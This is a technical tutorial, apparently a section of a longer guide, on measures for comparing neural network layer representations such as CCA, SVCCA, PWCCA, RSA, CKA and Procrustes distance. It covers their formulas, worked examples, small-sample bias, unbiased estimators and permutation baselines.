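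CCA treats both layers the same way. It looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. Then it looks for the next best pair, with the condition that the new sums are uncorrelated with the previous ones, and continues until it has as many pairs as the narrower layer has columns. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show how to find all the pairs at once. With Σ for covariance matrices, they compute

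$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2} = U \Lambda V^\top$$

The outer factors rescale each layer so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the result, and the diagonal entries of Λ are the canonical correlations. In the example they are 1 (for a) and 0 (for b and c), so their mean is 0.5.

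Some papers report the mean of the canonical correlations, and others report the mean of their squares. For correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the mean of the squares is 0.45, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

CCA rescales every direction to the same variance, so it ignores how much the activations originally varied along each one. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from transformers, where the learned scale of a normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by its own constant. CCA gives the same scores before and after this multiplication.

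They argue that a similarity measure should take the strength of each direction into account. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its input varies most, so XA and X are not equally useful to a network during training, even if suitable weights exist for both. They also found that image networks trained from different random starting points had similar high-variance directions. A measure that ignores strength would score two networks that agree only on their strongest directions the same as two that agree only on their weakest.

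This argument is persuasive for networks in training. It is weaker for a trained language model, because the model's weights can greatly amplify a direction with little variance, which may therefore still affect the output.

### When CCA finds a perfect match everywhere

In practice, CCA also needs many more inputs than coordinates. Subtracting the mean from a column makes its entries add up to 0, so with n inputs, such columns fill a space of only n − 1 dimensions. If a layer has n − 1 of these columns and none is a weighted sum of the others, then every possible column of another layer is a weighted sum of them.

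With four inputs, three columns are enough. If X had all of a, b and c, an arbitrary column such as (3, −1, −1, −1) would be an exact sum of X's columns, a + b + c. Every canonical correlation between X and any other layer would then be 1, even if the other layer consisted of random numbers.

Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every layer whose width is at least the number of inputs, provided the layer's rows are linearly independent. No variant of CCA with the same invariance can avoid this problem. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, any two layers would normally look identical on a recording of 4,097 tokens or fewer. Plain CCA would be useless in a model this wide on the 1,000 passages that Potter and colleagues used, with one row each.

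Scores remain too high well beyond this limit. For two unrelated layers of width d, the expected mean square of the canonical correlations over n independent tokens is d/(n − 1), which is still 0.2 for 20,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates. The same formula gives the expected R² of a regression between these layers when it is evaluated on the tokens used to fit it. Evaluating the regression on new tokens removes this upward bias. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) does this to compare two sizes of a model, using ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

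### SVCCA and PWCCA

Two variants of CCA give weak directions less influence. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first uses an SVD to find each layer's directions of greatest variance. It keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, discards the rest as mostly noise, and applies CCA to what remains. The score is the mean canonical correlation. In an image classifier with a 512-neuron layer, projecting the layer onto the best 25 directions from this method gave nearly the same accuracy as using all 512, which supports the idea that most directions matter little.

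They illustrate the need for the first step with three layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B and contain other useful information in C. Plain CCA gives the pairs A–B and A–C the same correlations. If the noise in B is weak, the SVD removes it, leaving 50 directions in B and 200 in C. But the SVCCA score divides by the smaller number of directions, which is 50 in both cases, so it is still 1 for both pairs. The difference appears only in the number of directions kept, which should be reported along with the score.

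The cut-off fully counts a direction just inside the 99% and ignores one just outside it. The paper defines the cut-off in its main text as 99% of the variance, but a formula in the appendix instead adds up the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. The appendix's rule usually keeps more directions.

Morcos and colleagues replaced the cut-off with weights. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a network and its own final version kept changing long after its accuracy had settled, which suggests that those directions don't matter for the task. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original layer:

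$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |h_i \cdot x_j|$$

Here ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation, hᵢ is the vector of the inputs' values along the corresponding direction of X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is column j of X. In tests on artificial data, adding unrelated noise dimensions sharply lowered the plain mean but barely changed PWCCA.

PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the layers, so swapping X and Y can change the score. Each weight is a sum of absolute dot products over individual coordinates, so rotating X can also change the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations removes the dependence on rotation and turns PWCCA into the regression R².

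### Comparing similarities among inputs

Another approach compares the inputs with one another within each layer, then checks whether the same inputs are alike in both layers. This avoids having to match directions between the layers.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. It computes a distance between every pair of inputs in each layer, then takes the rank correlation between the two layers' distances. With Euclidean distance, rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling a layer's activations doesn't change the result. Because RSA uses ranks, it depends only on the order of the distances, not on how much larger one is than another.

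In the example, the pairs of inputs furthest apart are 1–4 and 2–3 in X, and 1–3 and 2–4 in Y. The other four distances are equal within each layer. The two layers have no furthest pair in common, and the rank correlation between their distances is −0.5.

CKA uses similarities instead of distances. In its linear form, the table for X contains the dot product of every pair of rows, K = XXᵀ, and the table for Y is L = YYᵀ. CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For the example,

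$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&-2\\ 0&2&-2&0\\ 0&-2&2&0\\ -2&0&0&2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&-2&0\\ 0&2&0&-2\\ -2&0&2&0\\ 0&-2&0&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the products gives 16. The squared entries of each table add up to 32, so CKA is 16/32 = 0.5.

The same number can come from the columns. The sum of the products of matching entries equals ‖YᵀX‖², which Kornblith and colleagues use to write CKA as

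$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

In the example, the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is the dot product of a with itself, which is 4, so the numerator is 16. The matrices XᵀX and YᵀY each have two entries of 4 on the diagonal, so each norm is √32 and the result is again 0.5.

All of the agreement between K and L comes from their diagonals, which contain each input's similarity to itself. RSA leaves these entries out, which is why it gives such a different answer. An unbiased version of CKA also leaves them out and corrects for the means, and it too gives −0.5. Unbiased versions can go below 0, although Potter and colleagues describe them as ranging from 0 to 1. The diagonal matters a lot with only four inputs, but less as n grows.

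### CKA's weights

CKA and CCA are closer than they look. Let λᵢ be the strength of X's i-th main direction, measured as n times its variance, and let uᵢ list the inputs' values along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then, according to Kornblith and colleagues,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

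If we drop the strengths λ and μ from the numerator and divide by the width of the narrower layer instead, we get the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA is therefore a version of CCA that weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances. Kornblith and colleagues also show that CCA with a ridge penalty moves smoothly from CCA to CKA as the penalty increases.

If a direction that both layers share has 10 times the spread of another shared direction, it has 100 times the variance in each layer and so 10,000 times the weight. A high score may therefore come from only a few directions. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare models trained from different random seeds, points out that the score doesn't identify which features they share. The terms of the sum give some idea, since if one term accounts for nearly all of it, the score describes that direction.

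Scores near 1 can also hide sizeable differences, because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. A CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees between the two tables, and 0.95 to 18 degrees. Usama and Chang (2026) prove in *The System Prompt Illusion* that a small change to the activations lowers CKA in proportion to the square of the change's size. If a change lowers the score to 0.99, one twice as large would lower it to about 0.96.

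Because CKA subtracts column means, it also can't detect a layer adding the same vector to every token. CKA between the layer's input and output is then exactly 1, however long the vector is. This affects how to interpret Usama and Chang's own experiment, which measured how 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) changed the activations of 17 chat models. They counted a layer as changed if CKA between its activations with and without the prompt was below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, instructions to adopt a persona changed 50% of layers on average, while safety instructions changed only 7%. They concluded that the models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply.

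Yet a linear classifier could identify the type of prompt at every layer. This may be because safety prompts shift all tokens in roughly the same direction, which a classifier would detect easily and CKA would miss. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour considerably, so a CKA near 1 is weak evidence that a prompt has little effect.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* describes CKA as capturing "functional equivalence", which is too strong a claim. Two neighbouring layers can make quite different changes to the residual stream, and the stream can still be nearly identical after each of them.

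### Other kernels

Linear CKA, CCA and regression all miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose a coordinate in layer X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs, and layer Y contains its square, which takes the values 1, 0 and 1. The value in X determines the value in Y, but their correlation is 0, and so are all three scores.

CKA can detect some of these relationships if another similarity function (a kernel) replaces the dot product. The general formula uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent:

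$$\text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad \text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

K and L are now tables of kernel values, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H is the matrix that subtracts the mean. When the kernel is the dot product, the formula reduces to linear CKA.

The usual alternative to the linear kernel is the Gaussian kernel from the previous section. A small bandwidth σ makes the score depend on close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance within each layer, which makes the score independent of the layer's overall scale. The linear and Gaussian versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

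### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. If Q stands for any rotation or reflection, the squared distance is

$$\min_Q \lVert Y - XQ \rVert^2 = \lVert X \rVert^2 + \lVert Y \rVert^2 - 2\max_Q \operatorname{tr}(Y^\top X Q)$$

The lengths on the right don't depend on Q, so we only need to maximise the last term. Its maximum is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. If the singular value decomposition is XᵀY = USVᵀ, the best rotation is Q = UVᵀ. In the example, XᵀY has singular values of 4 and 0, and each layer has a squared norm of 8. The squared distance is 8 + 8 − 2 × 4 = 8, so the distance is about 2.83.

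This distance grows if both layers are scaled up. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts it with an angular version that ignores scale:

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\text{sum of the singular values of } X^\top Y}{\lVert X \rVert\,\lVert Y \rVert}\right)$$

In the example, the fraction is 4/8 and the angle is 60 degrees. CKA's numerator sums the squares of the same singular values, so the strongest shared directions count for more in CKA than in the Procrustes angle.

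Layers of different width can be compared by adding columns of zeros to the narrower one. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that this step is unnecessary, because a formula based on covariances gives a valid distance for any pair of widths.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalisation, the Procrustes distance between two sets of activations limits how differently linear probes will perform on them, averaged over decoding tasks. Because the limit applies to the average, a particular probe can still work much better on one layer than on the other.

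Rotations mix the coordinates, which is a drawback when studying single neurons. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) also describes a stricter distance that allows only reordering the coordinates, so that each neuron in one layer matches exactly one neuron in the other. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends this to layers with different numbers of neurons by allowing a neuron's match to be split among several neurons. Matching neurons this way seems better suited to MLP neurons than to the residual stream, because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

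### The case for true metrics

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Williams and colleagues point out that CKA, CCA and RSA don't guarantee this.

Suppose layer A consists of column a, layer C of column b, and layer B of both. CKA is 0.71 between A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C, which have nothing in common. If we use 1 − CKA as a distance, B is only 0.29 from both A and C, but A and C are 1 apart.

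This causes trouble for methods that group layers, because a clustering algorithm may put A and C in the same group when each is close to B. Some clustering and nearest-neighbour algorithms also have mathematical guarantees that hold only for true metrics. Converting the similarity into an angle solves the problem. The angles between A and B and between B and C are then 45 degrees each, and the angle between A and C is 90 degrees. This works for CKA because it is already the cosine of an angle between two lists of numbers. Williams and colleagues prove that the same conversion turns the mean canonical correlation into a true metric. Procrustes distance and its angular version need no correction.

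A true metric also makes it meaningful to add up distances from layer to layer. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) treats a network as a path with one point per layer. The total length of the steps is at least the distance from the first layer to the last, and equals it only if the path is direct. The triangle inequality makes no difference when the only question is whether layer 5 is more like layer 6 or layer 20, since converting CKA to an angle doesn't change the order of the scores.

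### Nearest neighbours

All the measures so far depend on the overall arrangement of the inputs. To test only whether similar inputs stay together, one can find each input's k nearest neighbours in both layers, compute the fraction that appear in both sets, and average this over the inputs. In the example with k = 2, input 1's neighbours are 2 and 3 in layer X and 2 and 4 in layer Y, so one of the two is shared. The same is true of the other inputs, so the score is 0.5. For unrelated layers the expected score is k/(n − 1).

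Small changes in distance can swap one neighbour for another, and the choice of k affects the result. With one row per token, the neighbours of "the" may be mostly other instances of "the", and a high score is then little evidence that the two layers treat context similarly.

CKNNA, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines this idea with CKA by using only the entries of K and L that belong to close neighbours. In the version in *RL's Razor* (2025), the numerator and denominator both use only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both layers, so the score ignores pairs that are neighbours in only one layer. If the layers shared just one neighbouring pair, the score would be 1 or −1 no matter how different everything else was. Using each layer's own neighbours in its part of the denominator avoids this problem.

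### One large direction

Now multiply the shared column a by 10 in both layers. Everything else stays the same, including the uncorrelated columns b and c.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.5 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Regression R² | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
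| Procrustes angle | 60° | 8° |
| Procrustes distance | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| RSA | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Linear CKA is now 160,000/160,016. CCA still gives 0.5 because half of each layer's directions match and CCA ignores their size. SVCCA drops b and c because a now accounts for 400/404 of the variance, slightly over 99%. With the cut-off in the appendix of *SVCCA*, it would keep both directions in each layer and still give 0.5. RSA rises only to 0.5 because it depends just on the order of the distances. The pairs that are furthest apart still differ between the layers, even though their distances (20.1) are barely longer than the next ones (20).

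All of these numbers are correct. The layers share 99% of their variance and half of their directions, and which of the two matters depends on the question being studied.

Massive activations have the same effect on real recordings. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token has two huge values. If every text has 512 tokens and the ordinary values are roughly Gaussian, the direction that separates first tokens from the rest has a variance of about 17,000, compared with about 360 for all other directions combined. Most middle layers have almost the same huge values, so linear CKA between two of these layers would be above 0.999 even if their representations of all the other tokens were unrelated.

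The best remedy is to leave out the rows with massive activations and recompute the score. If removing a handful of tokens changes the score a lot, the original score mostly reflected those tokens. Standardising each coordinate also helps, and in the example it brings CKA back to 0.5. But the result then depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the original layer can change the score.

A few extreme tokens may explain a result in *Wiring Beats Blending*, which computed linear CKA between all layers of two 24-layer models, using every token position. Layers 4 to 22 all scored close to 1 with one another, and only 12.5% of layers were most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other model. The paper attributes this to a known limitation of CKA and relies instead on its ridge regression, which explained 84% of the variance on new data. It doesn't report whether extreme tokens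 were responsible.

### Computing the scores

Linear CKA can be computed from either the n-by-n tables or the d-by-d products of columns, with the same result. A program can add up the d-by-d products as it records the activations. With n = 100,000 tokens and d = 4,096 coordinates, computing the d-by-d product XᵀX takes about 1/24 as much arithmetic as computing an n-by-n table.

The n-by-n tables can be faster when there are many sites and few inputs. Lee and colleagues recorded 11 sites per layer, which in a 32-layer model would make 352 matrices and 61,776 pairs. Column products require a separate large matrix multiplication for every pair, while n-by-n tables require one for each site and then a quick sum over the entries of two tables for each pair. For 10,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 at every site, the tables would need about 70 times less arithmetic, but storing them all would take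 141 GB.

Kernel CKA always requires n-by-n tables, which can be split into batches. *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026) uses batches to compare layers of a medical imaging model. It computes the three HSIC terms for each batch, averages each term over the batches, and only then divides. It uses an unbiased estimate of HSIC so that the score depends less on the batch size. The paper justifies batching on the grounds that CKA would otherwise require storing activations for the whole dataset, but linear CKA computed from column products doesn't require this.

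For n inputs and d coordinates per layer, CCA and Procrustes distance take about nd² operations to form the covariances and another d³ to decompose them. With 4,096 coordinates, the decomposition is manageable for one pair of layers, but the time adds up over hundreds of pairs. RSA takes n²d operations to compute the distances, plus the time to sort about n²/2 of them.

### How the measures compare

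The minimum sizes in the table below assume independent rows. Tokens from the same document are correlated, so more of them are needed. For regression, the mean squared canonical correlation, linear CKA and shared neighbours, these sizes bring the score of two unrelated layers down to about 0.01. SVCCA, PWCCA and the Procrustes angle use unsquared correlations and converge more slowly. If all directions are equally strong, they still give unrelated layers a score of about 0.08 at these sizes, which for the Procrustes angle means 85 degrees instead of 90. Cosine similarity (with means removed) and RSA average about 0 for unrelated layers at any size, so they need only enough rows to keep random variation small.

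| Measure | What it ignores | Smallest sensible n | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Length of each vector | A few hundred | Needs shared coordinates |
| Regression R² | Any invertible linear change to the predicting layer | 100 times that layer's width, or fewer if tested on new rows | Depends on which layer predicts which |
| CCA | Any invertible linear change to either layer | 100 times the larger width | Gives noise directions full weight |
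| SVCCA | Directions below the cut-off, and linear changes that don't affect which directions it keeps | 100 times the number of directions kept | Abrupt cut-off |
| PWCCA | Shifts and overall scale | 100 times the larger width | Changes if the layers swap places or the coordinates rotate |
| RSA | Rotations, shifts, overall scale and the exact size of distances | A few hundred | Small differences in distance can change the ranks |
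| Linear CKA | Rotations, shifts and overall scale | 100 times the effective rank (using 1/Σp²) | A few strong directions can decide the score |
| Procrustes angle | Rotations, shifts and overall scale | 100 times the width | Strong directions still dominate, though less than in CKA |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Everything except which inputs are closest | 100 times k | Depends on k and ignores the larger arrangement |

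## Tests of the similarity measures against known answers

Because the similarity measures often disagree, researchers test them on cases where they know roughly what the score should be. They retrain a network from another random start, damage a layer by a known amount, or compare two tables of random numbers. No measure does well on all of these tests. Many of the failures come from a few extreme inputs or from having too few inputs, and researchers can check for both.

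### Finding the same layer in a retrained network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

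They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. Each encoder has 12 blocks, alternating between attention and MLP, so random guessing would be right 8% of the time.

| Measure | Image networks | Transformers, output of the block | Transformers, after the residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
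| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Regression R² | 45.4% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

CKA was almost perfect on the image networks, where CCA did no better than guessing, but CCA beat linear CKA at both sites on the transformers. One likely reason is that CCA needs many more inputs than coordinates. There were plenty of tokens for the transformers, but convolutional layers can have more coordinates than there are images. CKA with a Gaussian kernel did best on the residual stream, but only with the right bandwidth. Its accuracy fell to 76.2% when σ was 0.2 times the median distance.

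The test checks only the order of the scores. A measure that gives the right layer 0.99 and all the others 0.98 would pass, even though its scores would be nearly useless for judging how alike two layers are. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth play the same role in every copy, which is plausible but not certain.

### Damage that a measure should detect

A useful similarity score should change when a layer loses information but stay much the same when only the random seed changes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested similarity measures against both requirements on BERT. They measured the distance between corresponding layers of models trained from different seeds. They then deleted principal components from the last layer of one model, starting with the weakest, until the damaged layer was further from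 the original than corresponding layers from two seeds are from each other. To see how much information had been lost by that point, they used a linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews, which had an accuracy of 80% on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Directions deleted before the distance exceeded the seed threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
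| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until only about 23 of the layer's 768 directions were left, because it gives heavy weight to directions with high variance. If a layer has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of 100 others, deleting the 100 weak ones leaves linear CKA at 0.995, while the Procrustes angle is 45 degrees.

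PWCCA detected the damage earliest but did badly on the other requirement. It scored layer 7 of one model as further from layer 7 of a retrained model than from any other layer of the same model. CKA distinguished the retrained layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first model. Procrustes distance performed between the two, distinguishing layers once they were four or five apart.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a correlation. They took the layer or model with the best accuracy on some task as a reference, and computed two numbers for each of the others: its distance from the reference and its gap in accuracy. A good measure should rank the distances in roughly the same order as the gaps. The table gives the rank correlations for the language models:

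| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Sentiment (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
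| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was a close second in each of the first four rows and had the best average by a small margin. The most surprising result is in the fourth row, which compares 100 BERT models that performed alike on ordinary test sentences, but whose accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs of sentences that share words without one implying the other. The distances between the models' activations on ordinary sentences alone partly predicted this difference in accuracy, so some of the variation between seeds that had counted against PWCCA was real. No measure was of much use in the last two rows.

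These results come from BERT, and the deletion test always removes the weakest directions first, which is the damage CKA is least able to detect. In 2024, Klabunde and colleagues covered a wider range of cases with ReSi, a benchmark of more than 20 measures on language, image and graph models. In one of its six tests, they trained groups of models on data with different shares of randomly assigned labels, then checked whether a measure scored models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. Another tested whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores. No measure did best in every case.

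### When a few inputs decide the score

Suppose a layer has 100 independent coordinates with variance 1, so a typical activation vector has length 10. If we record the activations for 10,000 inputs and move one vector by 1,000 in a copy of the matrix, linear CKA between the original and the copy is only about 0.10, even though the other 9,999 rows are identical. The move raises the variance in one direction from 1 to about 101, enough for that direction to dominate the score. If the move is parallel to the boundary of a linear classifier, the classifier still gives every input the same label as before.

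Davari and colleagues analysed moves of this kind in 2022. They also altered trained networks in ways that changed CKA greatly but hardly changed the networks' behaviour. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two layers work differently.

Extreme values that both layers share, such as massive activations, push CKA towards 1. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues compared the layers of image networks that were very wide or deep relative to the amount of training data. They found large blocks of layers that looked nearly identical, and traced the similarity to one dominant direction shared by the layers in each block. In 2022, they traced that direction to a small group of images that shared a simple property, such as background colour. The group differed between random seeds.

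But a block can also reflect real redundancy. Kornblith and colleagues trained image networks with their layers repeated two, four or eight times. In the deepest network, more than half the layers were very similar to the last layer by CKA. Classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving before the halfway point of the network, which suggests that the later layers added little. This network was 91.3% accurate, compared with 93.9% for the version without repeated layers. When CKA shows a block, training such classifiers and recomputing the score without the longest vectors can show which explanation applies.

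### Two tables of noise can score 0.80

Ordinary CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs. To measure the bias, let X and Y be n × p matrices of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y are unrelated, so their CKA should be 0.

The numerator of linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖². Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages n. There are p² entries, so the numerator averages np².

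For the denominator, each diagonal entry of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, and the square of that sum averages n² + 2n. The square of each off-diagonal entry averages n. Adding these up gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X^\top X\rVert^2 = p(n^2+2n) + p(p-1)n = np(n+p+1)$$

and the same for Y. Dividing one average by the other gives a good approximation to the expected score:

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np(n+p+1)} \approx \frac{p}{n+p}$$

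With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, it is 0.80:

| Inputs | Score for noise, width 768 | Score for noise, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

If the widths differ, the expected score is the square root of the product of the two values.

Real activations are less evenly spread than this noise, which makes the bias smaller. The same calculation with unequal variances gives a score of r/(n + r), where r is the effective rank, computed as 1/Σp². On 256 independent inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.16 if each had an effective rank of 50, and about 0.66 if each had an effective rank of 500. Effective rank varies with depth, so CKA can rise and fall across layers for this reason alone. Correlated tokens increase the bias because they count as fewer than n independent inputs.

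### The unbiased estimator

The bias comes from the diagonals of the similarity tables. In the 4,096-column example, the similarity of a noise vector to itself is about 4,096, while its similarity to another vector is typically around 64, positive or negative. Both tables therefore have large diagonal entries. With 1,000 inputs, the diagonal accounts for 80% of the sum of squared entries, which is also the score CKA gives.

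Song and colleagues published an estimator of HSIC in 2012 that removes this bias. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K\tilde L\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

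The first term multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The other two terms take the place of subtracting the means. Putting these estimates into the usual CKA formula gives what is called unbiased CKA, although only the HSIC estimates are unbiased, not their ratio. For the table of noise with 1,000 rows, the score would usually be within 0.003 of zero.

Linear CKA does not need the n-by-n tables for this. After subtracting the column means, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the squared lengths of row i in X and Y. The expression in square brackets then equals

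$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2 + \frac{\sum_i a_i \sum_i b_i}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i a_i b_i$$

In the previous section's four-input example, ‖YᵀX‖² is 16 and every squared length is 2, so the expression equals 16 + 64/6 − 2 × 16 = −5.33. For either layer compared with itself, ‖XᵀX‖² is 32 and the expression equals 10.67. The unbiased CKA is therefore −5.33/10.67 = −0.5, the value given in that section.

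Faumi and Sumanathilaka used this estimator to compare GPT-2 with its smaller copy. They used 1,000 texts and activations of width 768. With those dimensions, ordinary CKA could give unrelated layers a score of up to about 0.43. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with the same problem in neuroscience, where a brain recording often has far more measured channels than stimuli.

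### Shuffling the rows

A permutation baseline reveals the bias without any formula, and it works for every paired measure. Shuffle the rows of Y so that they no longer match the rows of X, recompute the score, and repeat a few hundred times. With one row per document, the code is short:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
real = score(X, Y)
null = np.array([score(X, Y[rng.permutation(len(Y))])
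                 for _ in range(200)])
adjusted = (real - null.mean()) / (1 - null.mean())
```

For the two tables of noise, the real and shuffled scores are both about 0.80, so the real score is no evidence that the tables are similar. If the real score were 0.85, the last line would rescale it to 0.25, where 0 is the average for shuffled rows and 1 is a perfect score. Plain CCA with fewer inputs than coordinates would give 1 both before and after shuffling.

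When every token is a row, the baseline depends on what is shuffled. Shuffling all the tokens means first tokens are mostly no longer paired with each other, which removes any similarity due to massive activations. A CKA of 0.999 that comes entirely from those tokens would then look impressive next to a baseline near 0. Shuffling whole documents of equal length, with each token kept at its position, still pairs first tokens with first tokens, so the baseline would also be about 0.999, making the problem obvious.

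An untrained model is another useful baseline. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base on 24 pairs of related words, then repeated the comparison with random weights in both models:

| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
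| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

By CKA, the two models were far less alike after training. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. If the scores are ordinary CKA, small-sample bias may explain much of the rest. The 24 pairs provide at most 48 rows, while the models have 896 and 768 coordinates. Evenly spread noise of that size would score above 0.9, and noise with an effective rank of 1 would score about 0.02. Large coordinates lower the effective rank, so unrelated data could produce scores close to both CKA figures.

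Shared neighbours gave the expected order, so Cárdenas Piepereit relied on this measure. But a network trained to translate Qwen2's activations into FLAN-T5's picked the right one of 20 test questions only 5% of the time, the same as guessing. So it is unclear how much the higher neighbour score means in practice.

In the same paper, Cárdenas Piepereit used randomly chosen pairs of words as a baseline, which exposed a mistake. Averaging activations over all of a text's tokens gave almost any two words a cosine similarity of about 1.000, including the random pairs. Leaving out the first token solved the problem.

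### Too few coordinates

Too few inputs make unrelated layers look alike, and too few coordinates make related layers look different. Suppose someone saves two separate random samples of m coordinates from the same layer. If these behave like random directions and there are unlimited inputs, CKA between the two samples is about

$$\frac{m}{m+r}$$

where r is again the layer's effective rank. With 100 coordinates in each sample and an effective rank of 300, the score is only 0.25, although both samples come from one layer. Chun and colleagues published an estimator in 2025 that corrects for limited samples of both inputs and coordinates. Recordings of brains usually need this because they cover a small fraction of the neurons. A language model's layer doesn't if the recording includes all its coordinates.

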